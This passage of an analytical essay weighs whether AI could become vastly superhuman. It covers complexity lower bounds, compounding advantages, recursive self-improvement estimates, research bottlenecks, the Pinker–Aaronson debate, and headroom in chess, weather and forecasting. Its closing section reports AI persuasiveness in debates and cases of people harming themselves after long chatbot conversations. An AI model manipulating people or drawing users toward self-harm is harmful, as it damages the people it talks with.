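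So the refutation does little to help a faster machine with 3-SAT, but it does more to undermine the critics' confidence. Most researchers took this barrier for granted for 27 years, although Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it, as he reminded AFP in an interview carried in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. If barriers that experts believe in can turn out not to exist, a mind that is better at finding algorithms might have an advantage that no comparison of running times would reveal. The next such algorithm could be practical or as impractical as this one.

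P versus NP is still open. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 in November, after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic version of the conjecture. That version is about two quantities calculated from an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is a sum of products of the table's entries, and the determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added. Schoolbook methods find a determinant in about *n*³ steps. The companies proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the permanent.

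### Floors under every mind

A proof that a calculation needs at least a certain number of steps applies to any person or machine that does the calculation. One example from 2026 involves multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the way students learn to do it takes *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reached *n*^2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2 because the result has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

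OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how an October paper gave a method that gets as close to this exponent as one likes, and a November paper proved that no method can have a lower one. The November proof shows that a faster method would allow certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, to be smaller than the minimum size that the proof separately establishes. For every *n* from 2 upwards, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

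Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by this lower bound than by the method, because he had expected any proof that the exponent is above 2 to be nearly as difficult as settling P versus NP. The paper containing the proof also had another lower bound that OpenAI hadn't announced. It shows that a circuit that checks a list of *n* items for duplicates needs at least *n*(log *n*)ᵃ logic gates, for some *a* greater than zero. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed this second bound while reading the proof.

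The complexity argument needs floors like these, because they limit how much a more capable mind can gain by finding a better algorithm. But they are too low to keep minds at the same level. With an exponent of 9/4, a thousandfold speed-up allows matrices about 22 times larger in the same time, compared with about 32 times larger if the exponent were 2. The floors also leave room for better algorithms. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications with the school method, while the minimum is about 2.8 million. Nobody has a practical method that comes close to the minimum, and Maier says the result won't change everyday computing.

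The minimum amount of work for one task doesn't apply to a slightly different task either. Suppose someone has already multiplied two matrices and only needs to check the answer. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found that they can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and see whether the results match. This takes about *n*² multiplications, and a wrong answer passes the test at most half the time. Twenty such tests let a wrong answer through less than once in a million times. For matrices with a million rows, one test takes about a sixteenth of the minimum number of multiplications needed to compute the product.

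## When does a small advantage grow into a large one?

A mind that is slightly better at each thing it does can end up far ahead, because some advantages multiply. They can multiply over the steps of a long task, over a series of contests, or when a mind uses each gain to produce further gains.

### A thousand steps

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 1,000-step task without a mistake only about 4 times in 100,000. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will do so 37 per cent of the time. Someone watching a few steps would hardly notice the difference, but the more reliable agent completes the task about 8,500 times as often.

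Checking for mistakes can give an agent the same advantage as a better mind. If the first agent checked each step and corrected nine out of ten mistakes, it would be about as reliable as the second. The advantage shrinks once mistakes are rare. Another tenfold improvement, from one mistake in 100,000 steps to one in a million, only raises the chance of finishing the task from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

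Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. In October they succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and the agents would complete about 21 per cent of tasks that take four to eight hours. They completed 35 per cent. One likely reason is that an agent may nearly always succeed at some kinds of task and nearly always fail at others, whatever their length. Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes. Small gains in reliability still help with long tasks, but less than the formula suggests.

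Advantages can multiply across abilities too. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen suggests that scientific output might depend on the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity. If ten such factors multiplied together, a 10 per cent advantage in each would increase output 2.6 times.

### Best of five

Branwen illustrates repeated contests with a match between the 2016 version of Komodo and Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Komodo's lead of 476 rating points gives it an expected score of 0.94 points per game. If Komodo won 94 per cent of games and lost the rest, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time.

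But because a draw counts as half a point, 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88 per cent of games, draws 12 per cent and never loses. It would then fail to win the match only if it drew all five games, about once in 40,000 matches. Programs have also improved since 2016. By 2025 a widely used rating list put Stockfish at about 3650, which gives an expected score of 0.988 against the same Carlsen. Without draws, Stockfish would lose a five-game match about once in 60,000. These figures are rough, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another rather than people.

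Komodo's advantage is already large in a single game. A side with a small advantage needs many more contests before it is almost sure to come out ahead.

| Games in the match | Stronger side wins 55 per cent of games | Stronger side wins 94 per cent of games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.8% |
| 101 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The table assumes that the weaker side doesn't learn from its defeats, and that whoever takes more than half the games wins. If the more capable side has to win every time, repetition helps the weaker side instead. A burglar who has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a guard on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts.

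### Toddlers, apes and culture

Human history is a precedent for a small difference growing into an enormous one. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Children and chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of these right. Other tests were social, such as learning how to open a tube by watching someone else do it. The children got about 74 per cent of these right and the apes about 35 per cent.

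Humans gave the tests, which may have helped the children on the social ones. Toddlers are also still developing, so the study doesn't show that adult humans and apes would reason equally well about objects if both grew up without teachers. It does suggest that an ability to learn from others appears early, before any large difference in physical reasoning.

Learning from others allows knowledge to accumulate, and small differences in reliability compound here too. If each generation has a 10 per cent chance of losing a technique, the technique has a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 generations. If the risk is 1 per cent, the chance of survival rises to 82 per cent. A species that copies slightly more reliably than another can therefore keep most of its inventions and build on them, instead of repeatedly losing them and starting again. Reliable copying isn't enough on its own, since people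 went through very long periods with few inventions, but without it they would have had little to build on.

This supports the idea that small advantages can compound, and suggests that the advantage may belong more to the group than to the individual. No one could invent writing, metalworking and antibiotics in one lifetime, and a person who grew up alone would probably have none of them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost some of their more complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because their smaller population had fewer experts to learn from. Other anthropologists dispute his reading of the evidence.

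If the group matters most, an AI slightly more capable than one person wouldn't automatically be more capable than humanity, which has billions of people and thousands of years of records. The better comparison is between humanity and many AI systems that share what they learn. These systems have an advantage because they can be copied. Branwen points out that producing a Go champion takes millions of children who try the game and at least 15 years of training, while anyone with another computer can copy AlphaZero. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can send in about two minutes. The copy has everything the original learned, although someone still has to pay for the hardware it runs on.

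Identical copies also have the same blind spots. A thousand people who disagree may find mistakes that a thousand copies of one mind would all miss, so a group of copies can probably discover less than we would expect from its size.

### Research that speeds up research

Compound interest is the most familiar form of reinvestment. After 50 years, someone who earns 8 per cent a year will have about 1.6 times as much as someone who started with the same amount and earned 7 per cent. It would take about 500 years for them to have 100 times as much. To pull far ahead of others quickly, a mind needs either a much larger advantage or a growth rate that increases.

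AI might manage the second if it takes over AI research. Suppose AI programs do all the research into making AI more efficient, using a fixed set of computers. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. The result depends on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done doubles.

Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the programs also work twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research, so it arrives in 71 per cent of the time the last one took. If *r* is a half, each doubling takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long.

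Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published a new estimate of the returns to efficiency (*r*) in October. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts *r* at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took a year. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
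|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 28 months | 30 years | 3,600 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 10 months | 8 years |
| 2.52 | 8 months | 2 months | 3 years |

The interval is wide enough to include both near-stagnation and an explosion. The table also shows no sudden change when *r* passes 1, since a value of 1.07 saves only about two years in ten. The table overstates the time saved, because it assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, when some of them would duplicate each other's work.

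Because the simple model assumes that research depends only on the total amount of work, it also implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Growth accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed set of computers is spread over more and more tasks.

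Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45 from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. Efficiency is therefore the more likely constraint. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other factors combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

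Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, though the figure seems to be rising.

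All these estimates come from a period when companies were also buying far more computing power every year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from, or depended on, the extra hardware. If so, *r* would be lower than estimated on a fixed set of computers. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, and nobody knows whether returns are similar for running them, which is what an automated researcher would do most.

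### Harder ideas and slow experiments

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for runaway growth is weak. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that a period of accelerating growth is not enough. One of his examples is a 1960 model which projected that the world's population, now about 8.3 billion, would become infinite in 2026.

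Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, so the industry had to greatly increase its spending and staff to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. He says artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

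This is right, but the feedback model already includes it. Whenever *r* is finite, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. The result depends on how quickly the difficulty grows, and Thorstad's semiconductor example suggests that it can grow quite slowly. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which would correspond to an *r* of about five. Extra transistors couldn't replace the engineers, so there was no runaway growth. AI research could be different if AI does replace its researchers, but its *r* may not be nearly as high.

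Another reply is that the supply of research may grow much faster than the difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort has been growing at least 25-fold a year, while the effective number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent. But some of the AI growth comes from buying more computers, so it wouldn't continue at that rate on fixed hardware. The feedback also has to end at some point. The paper's guess is that efficiency could rise about 100,000-fold from GPT-6, or about 17 doublings, before reaching an absolute ceiling, and returns might fall well before that.

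Bottlenecks are a separate difficulty, and Thorstad notes that a single one can be enough to slow growth. The usual way to calculate their effect is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 days of writing code, 30 days of waiting for experiments to run, and 10 days of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI writes the code 20 times faster, the coding takes 3 days and the project takes 43, so it goes 2.3 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would still take 40 days, or go 2.5 times as fast.

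OpenAI expects something like this, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company thinks tasks that are hard to automate could take up more of researchers' time and slow progress, and that computing power could matter more as other constraints ease. However fast an AI thinks, a training run won't finish any sooner on the same chips. Neither of Tadepalli's two conditions includes this limit on experiments, so his 49 per cent may be too high.

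Researchers can reduce the need for experiments by learning more from small trials, using better software to run each trial with less computing power, or looking for improvements that need no trials. In the 100-day project, suppose AI also made decisions ten times faster and chose experiments so well that they took 13 days instead of 30. The project would then take about 17 days, making it nearly six times as fast. Experiments would still take up most of that time, so further speedups would depend mainly on choosing them even better or buying more chips.

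### How far AI had sped up research by late 2026

OpenAI put the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks at 46 per cent, double its estimate of 23 per cent for March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35 per cent on those that involved launching them and 25 per cent on those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

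This is rapid progress, but it doesn't measure how much faster AI itself is improving. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. It also reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better at having ideas for long.

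Naam, who argued that designing better minds gets harder too quickly for runaway growth, now has data to support him. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, he calculates that agents reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasters who extrapolated from benchmarks expected tasks more than 30 times longer. He is right that those forecasts don't describe everyday work inside the companies, but requiring 80 per cent reliability can understate how useful agents are. A researcher can benefit from handing over work that the agent completes less than half the time if failed attempts waste little and are easy to spot. The same success rate is much less useful when mistakes are hard to spot.

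Naam also describes the most direct evidence of acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right. A company that spends its income from better AI on more chips is also reinvesting its gains, though more slowly than software can improve.

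Choosing good experiments is especially important because it reduces the waiting that, by Amdahl's law, limits the overall speedup. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems. Each model or human expert described experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them on a single chip, so programming skill didn't affect the result. Each had up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

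Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts in its use of chip time, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, doubled only about every 15 months and showed no such acceleration.

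Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They found no major component that was new to the research literature in the 540 model submissions they examined or in the human submissions, so this result doesn't show that the models are less original than the experts. The models did worse when they had to work out for themselves what counted as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

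When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the chance that better research judgement alone would produce self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. This assumes that the trend continues and that AI improves just as quickly at choosing which problems to work on. They didn't test the second assumption. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing it by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77 per cent. The second assumption therefore looks doubtful, although researchers' preferences are an imperfect guide to which research will succeed.

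In other sciences, the slowest part is often testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck and the checking of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders. If a laboratory can test four ideas a month and AI increases its supply from four to twelve, it still tests four and its backlog grows by eight a month. The laboratory gains only if it can pick better ideas or test them faster.

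Mathematics largely avoids this bottleneck because a program can check a formal proof quickly, without a laboratory or a clinical trial. This may help explain why AI advanced so fast in the field in 2026. It also suggests that the same systems will speed up biology or medicine much less until testing there becomes faster.

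## What could "vastly superhuman" mean, and where is there room for it?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a system could be far more intelligent than people. None requires the system to compute anything that a person with enough time and paper couldn't.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A thousandfold speed-up is a constant factor, so it doesn't change which functions the mind can compute.

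A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. Its builders can improve it by adding minds or organising them better. One universal machine can simulate all of them by running one step of each in turn, so the group belongs to the same computational class as its members.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* describes it as able to do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. The qualification "in practice" is important, because this form of superintelligence sounds the most like a difference in kind. On the Church-Turing thesis, there is no larger computational class for such a mind to belong to, so its advantage would come from a better program or from hardware that suited the program better.

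A fast mind can do the work of a group by dividing its time among a thousand problems, but a group can't always do the work of a fast mind, because adding people doesn't speed up a chain of steps that each depend on the last. Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, and that people have the same indirect reach if they can build any of the three. This resembles Deutsch's claim that people can catch up through technology, but being able to build a more capable mind doesn't make people as capable as that mind.

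### Einstein, a thousand times faster

In 2022, when GPT-3 was one of the best-known language models, Scott Aaronson and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker debated whether "superintelligence" is a useful idea. Aaronson published the first exchange on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules, so he concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets" but no general superintelligence. A commenter, Andrew Gauthier, replied that the same player can work out a good strategy under either set of rules. This is a good answer because people usually mean that ability when they talk about general intelligence.

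Aaronson said he couldn't define superintelligence, but he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. It would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Aaronson wrote that, given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is computation, the AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then imagined similar versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, working with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth.

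He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He argued that something could clearly count as superintelligent, so the remaining question was whether engineers could build it.

Pinker answered that intelligence is a set of mechanisms that do particular things, not a quantity that Einstein had a lot of. Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker didn't see why giving such advice in seconds would be superintelligent. This is a fair objection to calling a fast Einstein alone superintelligent, since "superintelligent" covers nearly all intellectual work. It is much weaker against the whole group that Aaronson described.

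Pinker also argued that a thousandfold speed-up would hardly help with scientific discovery. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a scientist has to know which few are worth considering. Aaronson replied in the comments that the simulation would be as good at this as Einstein was, because he had assumed a simulation with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and then made it a thousand times faster.

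A simulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster than the real one would make some discoveries much sooner but leave others out of reach. If Einstein needed ten years to find a theory, the simulation would need less than four days. If his methods would have taken 10²⁰ years, the simulation would still need 10¹⁷ years, so in practice it would never finish. The speed-up therefore helps with theories that Einstein could have found in a very long life, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

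The computer scientist Ernie Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms. He expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs, and he doubted that anyone could say how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered. Einstein's career gives this doubt some support, because he spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory that didn't work. Aaronson granted that Einstein working at his peak for a thousand years might produce little more than he actually did, but called that a radical position that needed its own defence.

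Pinker's strongest objection was that experiments take time however fast scientists think. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he wrote. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that faster thinking is enough "thinkism". He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading everything published so far and thinking about it.

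This is right when the necessary data don't exist, but sometimes the data exist for decades before anyone understands them. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years early. He was arguing with hindsight, though, and physicists in 1862 had much less reason to look for such a theory. Aaronson's example shows that a mind wouldn't need a new way of thinking to be far more capable than any person, but it doesn't show how much faster such a mind would advance science.

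### Superpowers

A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to a comic-book hero's superpowers. Anyone can imagine and would recognise Superman, but no single physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and no dose of steroids would produce one that did. Machines can do all of these things, but they use a different technology for each.

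Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have made the same objection to a device that plays music, keeps a calendar and sends messages. The sceptic would have been wrong, because a universal machine can do all three. This shows that a single device can have many unrelated abilities. Each ability still needs its own software, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that one program could be superhuman at everything.

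AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* has a humorous analogy that answers Pinker's view that intelligence isn't a single quantity. The analogy, borrowed from a 2017 paper on "super-sized machines", is that size isn't a single quantity either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by some measures and smaller by others, but we can know that a jumbo jet is larger than a person without settling such cases.

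Several of Pinker's remarks about AI are out of date. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs, except to show what it could do. AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Pinker also doubted that larger models would stop making silly mistakes, and he thought AI's successes came from engineering aimed at one problem at a time. A general-purpose model has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Aaronson named in 2022 as an example of a goal for a future AI.

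Pinker's remark that superhuman driving was "years if not decades away" has held up better. Although driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, LeCun's point about driving in all conditions still stands. Pinker's argument about experiments doesn't depend on what AI could do in 2022, so progress since then hasn't weakened it.

### From Candy Land to chess

Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at or near the maximum. Aaronson's reply to Pinker suggests that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the human brain were the best possible at everything. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited supply of energy all restricted the brain's size, and evolution never selected for skill at algebraic number theory.

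We can't tell from that how much *headroom* there is, meaning the distance between the best human performance and the best possible one. Headroom depends on the task. The children's board game Candy Land has none, because players make no decisions and the cards determine who wins.

Chess has a lot of room above the best human play. Handicaps measure this better than win rates, which can't rise above 100 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that when computers first overtook the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to put people ahead again. Programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. The best human play must therefore be at least that far from perfect, and probably further, because the programs aren't perfect either.

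The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that machines are so far ahead at chess because people are slow, and that speed is irrelevant to most real work. They think chess is an exception and expect to find few other mental tasks where human limits matter as much.

Protein structure is one counterexample. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accuracy had stalled at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold reached about 90. Mathematics could be another, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven, would show that specialists hadn't been close to the limit of what anyone could prove.

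Codebreaking gives a more exact comparison, because experts had recently tried the same task. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack in 60 hours that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

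Halving a key's strength means halving the exponent in the number of steps needed to break it, so a key that took 2¹²⁸ steps would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The result shows that the reviewers had missed something a more capable searcher could find, but not how far ahead the model was. The reviewers weren't working on HAWK full-time during the two years, and they might have found the attack in the third.

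### One more day's warning

Weather is a middle case because small errors in measuring the chaotic atmosphere grow quickly. If the errors double every day and a half, a forecaster who halves the initial error gains only a day and a half of useful forecast. As with exponentially hard problems, large improvements in method bring modest gains. Weather forecasts become random at about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

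Hurricane forecasts still had room to improve. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as accurate as two-day forecasts from earlier models. An extra day can be enough to evacuate a town, but this improvement is far smaller than the gap in chess.

DeepMind's model has also done better than people with good tools. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center can consult many models, including DeepMind's, before they issue an official forecast. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model's predictions of storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30 per cent better than the official ones, but its predictions of storm strength were only about as good. His figures cover the 2026 season up to 6 September, and a few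 unusual storms could change them.

### Predicting elections and wars

Narayanan and Kapoor chose two harder tests for AI: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools. They think such tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error, and that people already make little more than that.

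Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If the true probability is 70 per cent and the forecaster says 60, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The 0.21 comes from chance and the 0.01 from the forecaster's mistake, so even a perfect forecaster could remove only the 0.01.

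But what counts as chance depends on what the forecaster knows. A pseudorandom string, for example, looks like noise only to someone who can't find the key. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how the company's system read election results in Amharic in the Ethiopian election board's documents. Suppose such information lets a forecaster correctly give an event a 95 per cent chance when others can only give it 70. The best possible score then falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. An AI could therefore gain a lot by reading more, even if its judgement were no better than a person's.

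AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", who were consistently more accurate, and later teams of them did better still. This is a good argument against putting the limit exactly where the best people are now, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above them. AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example.

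AI has since caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though not clearly better. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems weren't competing against live forecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the lack of a live comparison.

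*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Many of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, nearly all (442) would have done better by copying the price they were shown, and none clearly beat it.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest, on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Two months earlier, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But as Hindustan Times points out, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months.

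These results make it hard to say that trained people are better than AI at short-term forecasting, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that AI will be meaningfully better. We'd expect equal scores if people and AI had both reached the limit, but also if AI were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level in 2026.

Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting is already close to its limit. He co-wrote a 2010 study that found prediction markets were only slightly better than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and box office revenue. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

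Alexander's own estimate uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He asks how high AI could score if its final lead over people matched some other known gap. The last column shows the average probability such an AI would give to events that do happen, when a prediction market puts them at 50 per cent.

| Known gap | AI's highest score | AI's forecast |
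|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Professional superforecasters to a leading team | 65 | 56% |
| Best human chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

These are rough guesses, but they show how a task could leave room for improvement without allowing anything like clairvoyance. A small advantage can be valuable if it can be used often. A bettor who wins 54 per cent of even-money bets, and stakes 8 per cent of their money each time, will typically double their money in about 216 bets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, though he told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money.

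There may be more room for improvement on other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that nobody has yet shown how well AI can predict the effects of a policy, or events decades away. It also reports that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and the proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November. Events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that better forecasts were possible.

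### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is thinner. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already failing, and cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction is about persuading them to act against their own interests. The reply also cites cases in which people harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious, but they don't show whether a skilled human manipulator would have had less influence.

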